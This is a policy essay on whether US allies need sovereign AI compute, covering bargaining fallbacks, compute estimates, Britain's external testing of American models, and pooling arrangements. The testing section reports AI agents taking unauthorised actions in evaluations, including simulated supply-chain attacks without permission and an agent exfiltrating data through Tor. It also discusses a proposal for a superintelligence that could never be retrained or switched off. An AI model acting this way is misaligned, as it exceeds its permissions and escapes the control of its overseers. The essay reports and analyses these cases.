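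Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose mostly domestic remedies: audits for hidden loyalties, rules on what government AI may do, several suppliers for military AI, and access to powerful AI capabilities for more than one institution. Congress or an American court could use that access much more directly than the operators of a German data centre could.

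In a later essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that if the United States became globally dominant and its political system then failed, the failure would be global too. He adds that strong allies would have their own reasons to want American democracy to survive, and to want several American AI companies competing for their business. But he advises allies against building frontier models, because catching up looks too hard. He recommends instead that they host data centres, invest in the leading companies and make themselves useful to Washington.

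In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that an ally needs its own frontier model if the best models bring decisive power and Washington can't be trusted to share them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build a frontier model together, since none could do it alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that such countries can collectively keep meaningful choices even though none can match the United States or China.

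### How much compute each check needs

These writers are partly talking about different checks, and the requirements vary enormously.

| Check | Compute, in H100-equivalents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a threat to essential services | About 100,000 for ten million public employees who use it heavily | An open-weight model several months behind the frontier |
| Bargaining over access for a whole economy | About 500,000 for the EU's population, and far more if businesses rely on agents | One good enough that companies would really use it |
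| Testing American models | A few servers to a few thousand chips | Access to the American model itself |
| Defending networks | About 5,000 for 10,000 AI agents | As close to the frontier as possible |
| Taking in a frontier company | A million or more | The company would bring its own |

The first two rows are rough because they use the earlier estimate of one H100-equivalent for every thousand ChatGPT users. The first also assumes that each public employee uses the model ten times as heavily as the average ChatGPT user. A single large gigafactory would cover the first row if the software was installed and tested in advance. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends roughly this for most countries, with domestically run models below the frontier and import deals with several suppliers.

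### A worked example of bargaining

A fallback can be useful even if the ally never switches to it, because it changes what the ally will give up to keep its American supply. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to an ally, in whatever unit it likes. With no fallback, losing it costs 100, so the ally should accept any demand that costs less than that. With a fallback worth 30, losing American AI costs only 70:

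most the ally will concede = value of American AI − value of fallback = 100 − 30 = 70

Now suppose Washington demands a trade concession that would cost the ally 80. Giving in would leave it with 100 − 80 = 20, while refusing would leave it with its fallback, worth 30, so it refuses. Without the fallback, refusing would leave it with nothing, so it would give in. Even with the fallback, the ally would accept a demand costing 60, because giving in would leave it with 40, which is more than 30.

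American officials also have to believe in the fallback. If they think it is worth nothing, they may demand 80, be refused and cut the ally off, which leaves both sides worse off. An allied government would therefore strengthen its bargaining position more by publicly running a ministry on the fallback for a week than by keeping a secret reserve of chips.

The example also shows why allies may lose bargaining power even as their own models improve. If American AI became worth 300 and the fallback 60, the ally would concede up to 240, even though its fallback had doubled in value. The gap between the two sets this limit, and it varies by user. An older model might provide 90% of the value for a tax office, but it provided much less for a bank's security team in June 2026.

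Davidson thinks China is the only alternative strong enough to sway Washington. In his Forethought essay, he suggests that allies be willing to turn to Beijing if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security, and ultimately threaten to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment. Allies' control of that equipment is a separate source of leverage that doesn't depend on owning data centres. Threatening to sell to China might well frighten Washington. But if an ally came to rely on models hosted in China, Beijing could cut it off, as Washington can now.

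Downloading Chinese models carries less of that risk. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht said that for some uses they would be "an attractive back-up". Allied chips are most useful for running such models, because an ally can then get much of the benefit of a Chinese alternative without changing sides.

### Testing American models from outside

Britain has the best record of checking American AI without building its own. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding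 in three of ten attempts.

The institute also publishes results that American companies might prefer to keep quiet. British testers ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity evaluations before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets without permission, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. American senators and journalists can use such findings, so testing is the only check on the list that could influence how Americans govern their own AI.

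Testers need little compute for this, but full testing depends on access that only the model's developer can grant, however many gigafactories a country builds. As a "trusted testing partner", AISI can switch off a model's safety filters and measure what the model is capable of. If a company withdrew that access, British testers would have only the access ordinary customers have, and could not test unreleased models.

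That nearly happened in September 2026. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had tested that model first.

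The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable aim when a new model can find unpatched flaws, since every extra organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak. It would justify a delay of days or weeks, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a close ally's testers out until after release, when any paying customer can use the model.

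The administration soon backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a *Telegraph* report of October 11 that companies could again give the institute early access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. So the check survived, but Washington had shown that it could suspend that check with a request, without issuing an order.

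Outside evaluators' access to AI models is often poor even when everyone is cooperating. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

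Testing AI systems is also risky, so a country that wants to do it needs secure machines more than it needs many of them. On July 28 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent was responsible. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during the institute's tests, though it identified no real-world harm.

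Sovereign compute could make it harder for AI companies to refuse testing. British testing is voluntary, but eWeek reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out making it a legal requirement. If Britain banned untested models, some companies might stay away, and Britain would have to manage without their models. In the bargaining example, a country with a fallback would lose 70 by holding out, compared with 100 for a country without one. The EU could make the same threat more forcefully, because it is a bigger market and already regulates frontier models.

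### Defence, and somewhere to go

Allies also need to defend themselves against AI attacks by criminals, China or, in the worst case, a hostile American government. The number of chips this requires is manageable. If the three servers that hold one copy of Kimi K3 could run 50 agents at once, 10,000 agents searching for flaws in hospital and power-grid software would need 200 copies, or 4,800 H100s. That is less than a twentieth of the chips in a large gigafactory.

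The strength of the model is a bigger problem. With open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, an ally relying on them in December would have roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had in May. Since then, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both solved the hardest simulated network that British testers had built. An older model still helps, because it can find many of the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests showed in June. It should also defend reasonably well against criminals, who mostly have to use the same downloadable models, but it would be a poor defence against a government that kept the best models for itself.

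After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, some Europeans hoped that AI companies could check the American government by moving abroad if it mistreated them. Leicht noted in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic alone had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online, while the EU's entire network of public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips. He warned that even a public offer would hurt Anthropic, because the company would have to reject it loudly to avoid looking disloyal.

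Washington could also stop a company from leaving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the government could use export controls to keep the company's chips in the country, and emergency powers to freeze its money and block the transfer of its models. A company that left anyway would struggle to buy new chips or find a bank willing to deal with it.

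Redwood Research thinks individual researchers could probably leave, though what they remembered would not be enough to build a competitive company. But researchers who had quit over safety wouldn't need to compete. With a good open-weight model and a few thousand chips, which Europe already has, they could study how models deceive their users or how to detect a model's hidden loyalties, and publish what they found.

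### What allied compute cannot reach

None of this would give an ally leverage over what Americans do to one another. In the bargaining example, Washington wants something from the ally, and the fallback makes it easier for the ally to refuse. A president who used AI to watch journalists or replace disobedient officers would not be asking Germany for anything, so Germany would have nothing to refuse. It could protest or impose sanctions, but it would not need its own compute to do either.

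The same goes for models that American companies use only inside their own laboratories. Outside testers see the models that companies choose to show them, usually shortly before release. The people that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about would be using a model months before its release, or one that nobody planned to release. A cluster in Germany or Japan would not help either government find out that such a model existed.

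Hosting American companies' machines would give allies a little more influence. Leicht argues that if allies could take 10% of the world's inference compute offline, prices would jump everywhere, much as oil prices do when a medium-sized producer stops exporting. If about half of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents were used for inference in January 2026, allies would have needed to host about 750,000 to control a tenth of that compute, which is more than the seven gigafactories' combined minimum. Taking the machines offline would also cut off allies' own users. The threat might persuade OpenAI to lobby the White House, but a president set on keeping power might not listen.

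One demand in Davidson's Forethought essay would bind the American government directly. Allies would insist that any superintelligent AI be designed to refuse to help the United States crush them. But he admits this would only really work if Americans could never retrain the system or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to a machine. That seems worse than the problem it is meant to solve. He also makes smaller, more sensible demands, such as publishing the rules that the US government's AI systems follow and designing military AI to obey international law.

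### Four objections

**The gap is too wide.** Leicht makes this case well, although he supports allied independence in principle. He argues that a "fast-follower", a company that stays a few months behind the leaders, doesn't help in either situation that matters. If Washington withholds the best models and they prove decisive, having the second-best won't protect allies, and if Washington keeps selling the best models, allies should buy those. He estimates that a real frontier project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips (around 7 million H100-equivalents, or nearly twelve times the gigafactories' minimum) and cost about $500 billion over four years. He told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

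Those numbers make an allied frontier model very unlikely, as Leicht concludes. But he overlooks situations that allies have actually faced, such as losing access to a model for 18 days or having to wait while American organisations got it first. A six-month-old model is useful in those situations. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but says it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. That is a fair warning about how ministers might read it, but Leicht is still right that a second-rate model would not restrain a government with a decisive lead.

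**Washington might retaliate.** Leicht told Reed that the United States could respond to an allied frontier project by imposing tariffs or cutting intelligence cooperation. It could also withhold chips and the AI coding agents that now do much of the work at frontier companies. He expects it to draw individual members away, for example by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. In the bargaining example, a fallback worth 30 would leave the allies worse off if it provoked tariffs that cost them 40.

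So far, Washington's reaction seems to depend on whether American companies lose business. The United States is not publicly known to have punished South Korea for the frontier project it announced in October, or the EU for its gigafactories, and both plan to buy American chips. Trump's threats have targeted European digital rules that he considers unfair to American companies. A modest fallback built on Nvidia hardware would probably not provoke retaliation. An open attempt to match OpenAI would be much more provocative, and nobody has tested how Washington would respond.

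**Allied governments can abuse AI too.** Yoon was the elected president of a democratic ally. Sovereign compute also removes one safeguard, a supplier that can refuse. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance, but a government that runs a downloaded model on its own chips doesn't need a supplier's consent. This matters most in the Gulf monarchies, which have no independent parliament to object.

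Davidson replies that many allied democracies look more robust than the American one, so spreading power among them should make the world safer on average. That is plausible for Finland or Japan, though it could look wrong after one election. A better answer is to build safeguards into the programmes themselves. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* would work as well in Seoul or Paris as in Washington, and they would be easy to add while most of the data centres are still unbuilt.

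**A second centre of power could start a race.** Davidson lists this as one of the downsides of strengthening allies, along with a higher risk of war and more difficulty in stopping the spread of dangerous biology. The risk of a race is somewhat less worrying for the programmes that exist, because in the racing model discussed earlier, a competitor that everyone knows to be far behind doesn't change how careful the leader can be. Allies with some bargaining power might also press Washington and Beijing to slow down, which Davidson counts as a benefit.

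Leicht thinks his project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, after spending hundreds of billions of dollars of public money under constant pressure from Washington. Its managers would have strong reasons to skip any test that put them further behind.

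## Would shared or mutually dependent compute work better?

Allies would probably get the best value from a fallback that several of them ran together, with chips in each country and the same tested software on all of them. It could keep hospitals and tax offices working through an American cut-off, but it would not train a frontier model or give allies much say over how American companies train theirs. No proposal so far would do all three at a price governments would accept.

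The main alternatives to separate national programmes are closer integration with the United States, a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and pooling compute among allies without it. The table compares them using the same four tests. It separates pooling to run existing models from pooling to build new ones, because running them is a far smaller job.

| Arrangement | Survives an American cut-off? | Reaches useful scale? | Preserves oversight of frontier AI? | Will governments pay? |
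|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration with the US | Hosted models no; locally run chips for some years | Yes | Only as far as Washington wants | Yes, because companies pay most of the cost |
| Coalition of democracies with the US | Only if Washington limits its own powers | Yes | Best prospects, through shared tests and incident reports | Probably, since it mostly needs faster permits |
| Shared fallback without the US | Yes, for some years | For essential services | Little effect | Probably |
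| Shared frontier lab without the US | Only if it already has its chips | Possibly | Adds a developer that someone must oversee | Almost certainly not |

### Buying the American stack

President Trump launched the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under it, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the US government helps promote and finance the sales. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign infrastructure, data and models under their own control. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay in a policy newsletter, says that a National Champions Initiative would include a partner country's own AI companies in the package.

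The State Department criticizes sovereignty more bluntly. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model in markets too small to support even one. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity". He wants countries to invent something new and buy the rest from partners they trust. His example is 5G. No American company made the core equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and built the cloud services and software that ran over it.

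Helberg is right that forty small clouds would waste a lot of money, but that is as good a reason for ten allies to share one cloud as for all ten to buy from Amazon. His 5G example also leaves out Huawei. Congress provided nearly $5 billion to help small American carriers remove Chinese equipment, because it didn't trust the government behind the supplier. Since June, allies have had a similar but milder worry about American suppliers.

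Consensus Drift points out that neither official explains how a buyer can be sure that Washington won't withdraw the technology. The essay calls for commitments on access and licensing that outlast elections. It also concedes that the United States can't promise to supply a country that becomes an adversary, and Washington would presumably decide which countries had become adversaries. A promise of 90 days' notice might be easier to get, and it would help a ministry a lot if it had a fallback ready. But Washington would want an exception for emergencies, and it treated the June jailbreak as an emergency.

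### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Helberg also designed Pax Silica, the State Department's partnership for securing supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed with him on December 12, 2025. Ten more countries signed at a second summit in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined as the summit opened on June 23, the same day Helberg attacked digital sovereignty.

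The EU had largely decided to join Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, before Washington cut off Fable 5. Paulic reported in *EU member states set to authorise Commission* that national governments were due to give their final approval on June 8, four days before the US order. According to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, France and several other countries had asked whether membership would restrict the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining. After consulting the State Department, the Commission confirmed that the alliance's declaration was not legally binding.

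That reassured France, but it also means the EU can't hold Washington to anything. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published 13 days after the order, promises better coordination among trusted partners but doesn't mention guaranteed access to American models.

Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, but this didn't exempt it from American chip rules and did little to protect its supply. In November 2026, after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* story, says that Chinese AI developers had favoured these countries. One Singapore cloud company was planning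 to lease capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Washington therefore had a real problem to solve, and Nvidia, not the government, chose to halt the shipments.

Pax Silica also does little for oversight. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) confirms that Estonia signed the declaration and became an observer in the Pax Silica partnership. Estonia must still apply the EU's AI Act, so the declaration hasn't removed any safeguards there, but signatories may find it awkward to ask for new ones.

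### Compute in exchange for access

Leicht thinks integration could work if American companies came to need America's allies, which he calls mutual codependence. His main proposal is "compute for access". An ally would help a company such as Anthropic build a large data centre quickly, and in return the company would promise in writing to sell its models in the ally's country on the same terms as in the United States.

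Leicht explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, a week after the June order. AI companies are short of computing power for inference, and many would like some of it outside the United States in case American voters turn against data centres. If Washington later considered restricting exports, a company with contracts in Britain would have a reason to lobby for a British exemption. Leicht hopes that someone involved in the decision would then think, "Maybe we don't screw over our allies in this moment."

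Leicht prefers deals with companies because governments can reopen an agreement over something unrelated. In December 2025, he says, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. But a company's promise doesn't bind the Commerce Department, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning*, an essay he co-wrote that February, still left open how to guarantee lasting access.

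Equal access would also have helped only a little in June. Leicht points out that the order did not violate equal access at first, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. The first organisations that Washington let back into Mythos 5 were all American, but Leicht doesn't expect a commercial deal to cover such restricted models. To use those, allied companies would have to meet American security standards and satisfy Washington about their ties to China.

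Many allies would struggle to build data centres fast enough to keep their side of the bargain. Leicht thinks companies want a big data centre within about 18 to 24 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE can usually meet that timeline, but that a typical German project takes nearly twice as long.

Even the UAE had little bargaining power. Chatham House says it aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength, but Leicht says it had trouble getting Washington to allow the chip exports at all and could not ask for much more. The terms of the deal support Leicht's account, because the UAE gave up Chinese technology and reserved the campus for customers that Washington accepts.

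The larger objection is that the dependence is lopsided. An American company that lost a data centre in Finland would have to find capacity elsewhere, while Finland could lose the best models available. Even control of a vital supply doesn't seem to correct this imbalance. Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints*, based partly on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, treats ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, as the case where a middle power was most likely to have leverage. It concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because Washington could push back through trade, finance and security.

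Leicht accepts much of this. Days after the order, he wrote that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration, but he still considers codependence the best option available. That is reasonable if an ally gives up little for an access deal. The deal might make a cut-off less likely, but the ally would still need AI models it could run if one happened.

### A coalition with Washington in it

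In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues made the case for a coalition of democracies, arguing that the United States cannot build enough AI infrastructure alone. Electricity is getting scarce, voters increasingly oppose data centres, and some customers need computing nearby for speed or legal reasons. The Gulf states can't meet the shortfall by themselves because together they generate less than half as much electricity as India. The United States, its allies and India together would have nearly three times as much electricity as the United States has alone.

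The coalition would be a loose network with no central authority. Members would speed up security reviews of one another's investments, recognise one another's AI safety tests, and agree common rules on transparency and incident reporting. Governments with strong AI security institutes would do safety research together. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) goes a little further and calls for the United States and its allies to set up shared public institutions.

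This plan does best on oversight, because it would bring the country with most of the frontier developers under common rules. It should also be affordable, because companies would pay for the data centres.

The weak point of shared compute is that the United States could still cut off its allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' worries about American reliability understandable but consider American technology and leadership indispensable. They also suggest using export rules to steer chips towards members. They offer the AI Diffusion Rule as one model, preferably with terms that allies have helped to negotiate. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary when her department issued that rule, so he knows the policy well and has some reason to defend it. Negotiation would have given Poland a chance to object to its quota. But unless Congress wrote the result into law, a new president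 could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped the original.

Brookings has a more modest version, "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on at each layer, find several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that let it move its work between them. This wouldn't restrain Washington either, but it costs little and would make any fallback easier to use, since a tax office, for example, can switch models over a weekend only if its software can run on both.

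In September 2025, before the Greenland dispute and the June order, Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* proposed a European-led alternative to American and Chinese technology that would ideally include the United States. American participation would help with money and chips, but it would also make the alternative rely on the supplier it was supposed to insure against.

Britain is seeking an agreement on AI oversight that isn't tied to compute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a serious agreement there would reach nearly every frontier developer. The compact would cost very little, but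 it would supply no chips, and Burnham would need Washington's support for checks on American companies.

### Pooling without the United States

Mark Carney made the political case for pooling at Davos in January 2026. He argued that middle powers negotiate from weakness when each deals with a great power alone, and that investing in resilience together is cheaper than building separate fortresses. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between great powers and the largest cloud companies.

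Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that such coalitions would be too small to compete with China. That is a strong objection to a shared frontier lab, but not to a fallback, which only has to run existing models. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues for something close to a fallback, in which countries other than the United States and China pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, while each specialises in what it does well. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also prefers small groups with complementary strengths to national independence.

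US allies already have some arrangements for sharing compute. EuroHPC buys supercomputers jointly, and Britain joined it in 2024. Earlier that year, Britain and Canada agreed to explore ways of sharing computing power for research. The French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on methods that let national centres train a model together while each keeps control of its own data. But these are research projects, and none entitles a government to computing capacity in an emergency.

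Sharing an emergency reserve saves less money when its members are likely to need it at the same time. Suppose five countries each have two million public employees, and each needs 20,000 H100-equivalents to keep its essential services running. If Washington cut off only one of them, a shared reserve of 20,000 would be enough, at about €40 million a year per country. If it cut off all five at once, as the June order did, each would get only 4,000. Covering all five would take 100,000, at about €200 million a year per country, the same as buying the chips separately.

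The five countries could still avoid duplicating the work needed to use the chips. They could test one set of models, train one group of engineers to run them and write one set of emergency procedures. If only one country lost access, the others could lend it capacity, provided they were willing to risk annoying Washington. Most of this works with 20,000 chips in each country, because inference is easy to split between sites.

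Allies could also pool their bargaining power. guywj proposes that, before spending anything on a frontier lab, they use ASML's machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment and other supplies as joint leverage to negotiate access to American models. This would cost almost nothing, but governments would have to stick together under pressure. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers look for other suppliers. That warning applies less to ASML, which would take many years to replace, than to cheap electricity or data.

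### Sites, shares and vetoes

A shared frontier lab would raise much harder questions, because its members couldn't spread training across every country as easily as inference. Every member would want to be the host, because the host gets the jobs and taxes and has physical control in a crisis. Close allies sometimes keep scarce goods for themselves. In March 2020 France requisitioned face masks and Germany banned their export, even though Italy, a fellow EU member, was desperately short of them.

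The allies would also have to decide who may use the machines. If every ally could use the lab's models whether it paid or not, each would prefer to let the others pay. EuroHPC deals with this by sharing out computing time roughly according to contributions. Leicht suggests something similar for his proposed lab, where core members would have full votes and other countries that contribute money would have guaranteed access but not a full vote.

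Vetoes could slow the project down. If ten governments each independently had a 95% chance of approving the yearly budget, all ten would approve it only about 60% of the time, and the chance of four years without a veto would be about 13%. Leicht would therefore collect most of the money and other resources at the start, in a form that a departing member couldn't take back. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the lab, and the lab's leaders would otherwise run it like a private company.

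If governments handed over their money in advance and promised to keep out of the way, the lab would be protected from political interference, but a government that thought a training run was dangerous would have less power to stop it. The czars are supposed to convey governments' limits on safety and security, and members could give an independent safety body the right to halt training. That would also be a veto, but a much narrower one than ten governments voting on every budget.

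Leicht compares the lab's ownership to that of Airbus. Governments would carry the early risk and own the lab, and they could sell shares later if it succeeded. Limits on selling shares early would give them a reason to stay. The comparison is weaker on revenue, because an airliner can sell for decades while a frontier model is out of date within months. The lab would have to keep spending heavily after its first success.

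The talent might be available. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calculates that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though many of them presumably have well-paid jobs in California. Chips are a bigger worry, since Washington could refuse to export them to a rival. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a block on chips by withholding chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Leicht admits that this is highly risky, and it would use up leverage that could otherwise help allies get access to American models.

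He thinks Canada, Australia and the EU are the most likely members, and expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay close to Washington at first. His $500 billion over four years would cost the first three about 0.5% of their combined economic output each year, or a little under 0.4% if the other three joined. More than half would go on chips and data centres, about $65 billion on staff, and $80 billion on keeping voters' support, for example through energy subsidies and payments to people the project harmed.

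Rich countries have found sums like that in emergencies, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury would agree to pay its share now. The EU has firm public funding of only about €2 billion for its gigafactories, which supports his view. The five-country fallback would need about €1 billion a year in total, less whatever its members earned by renting out idle chips.
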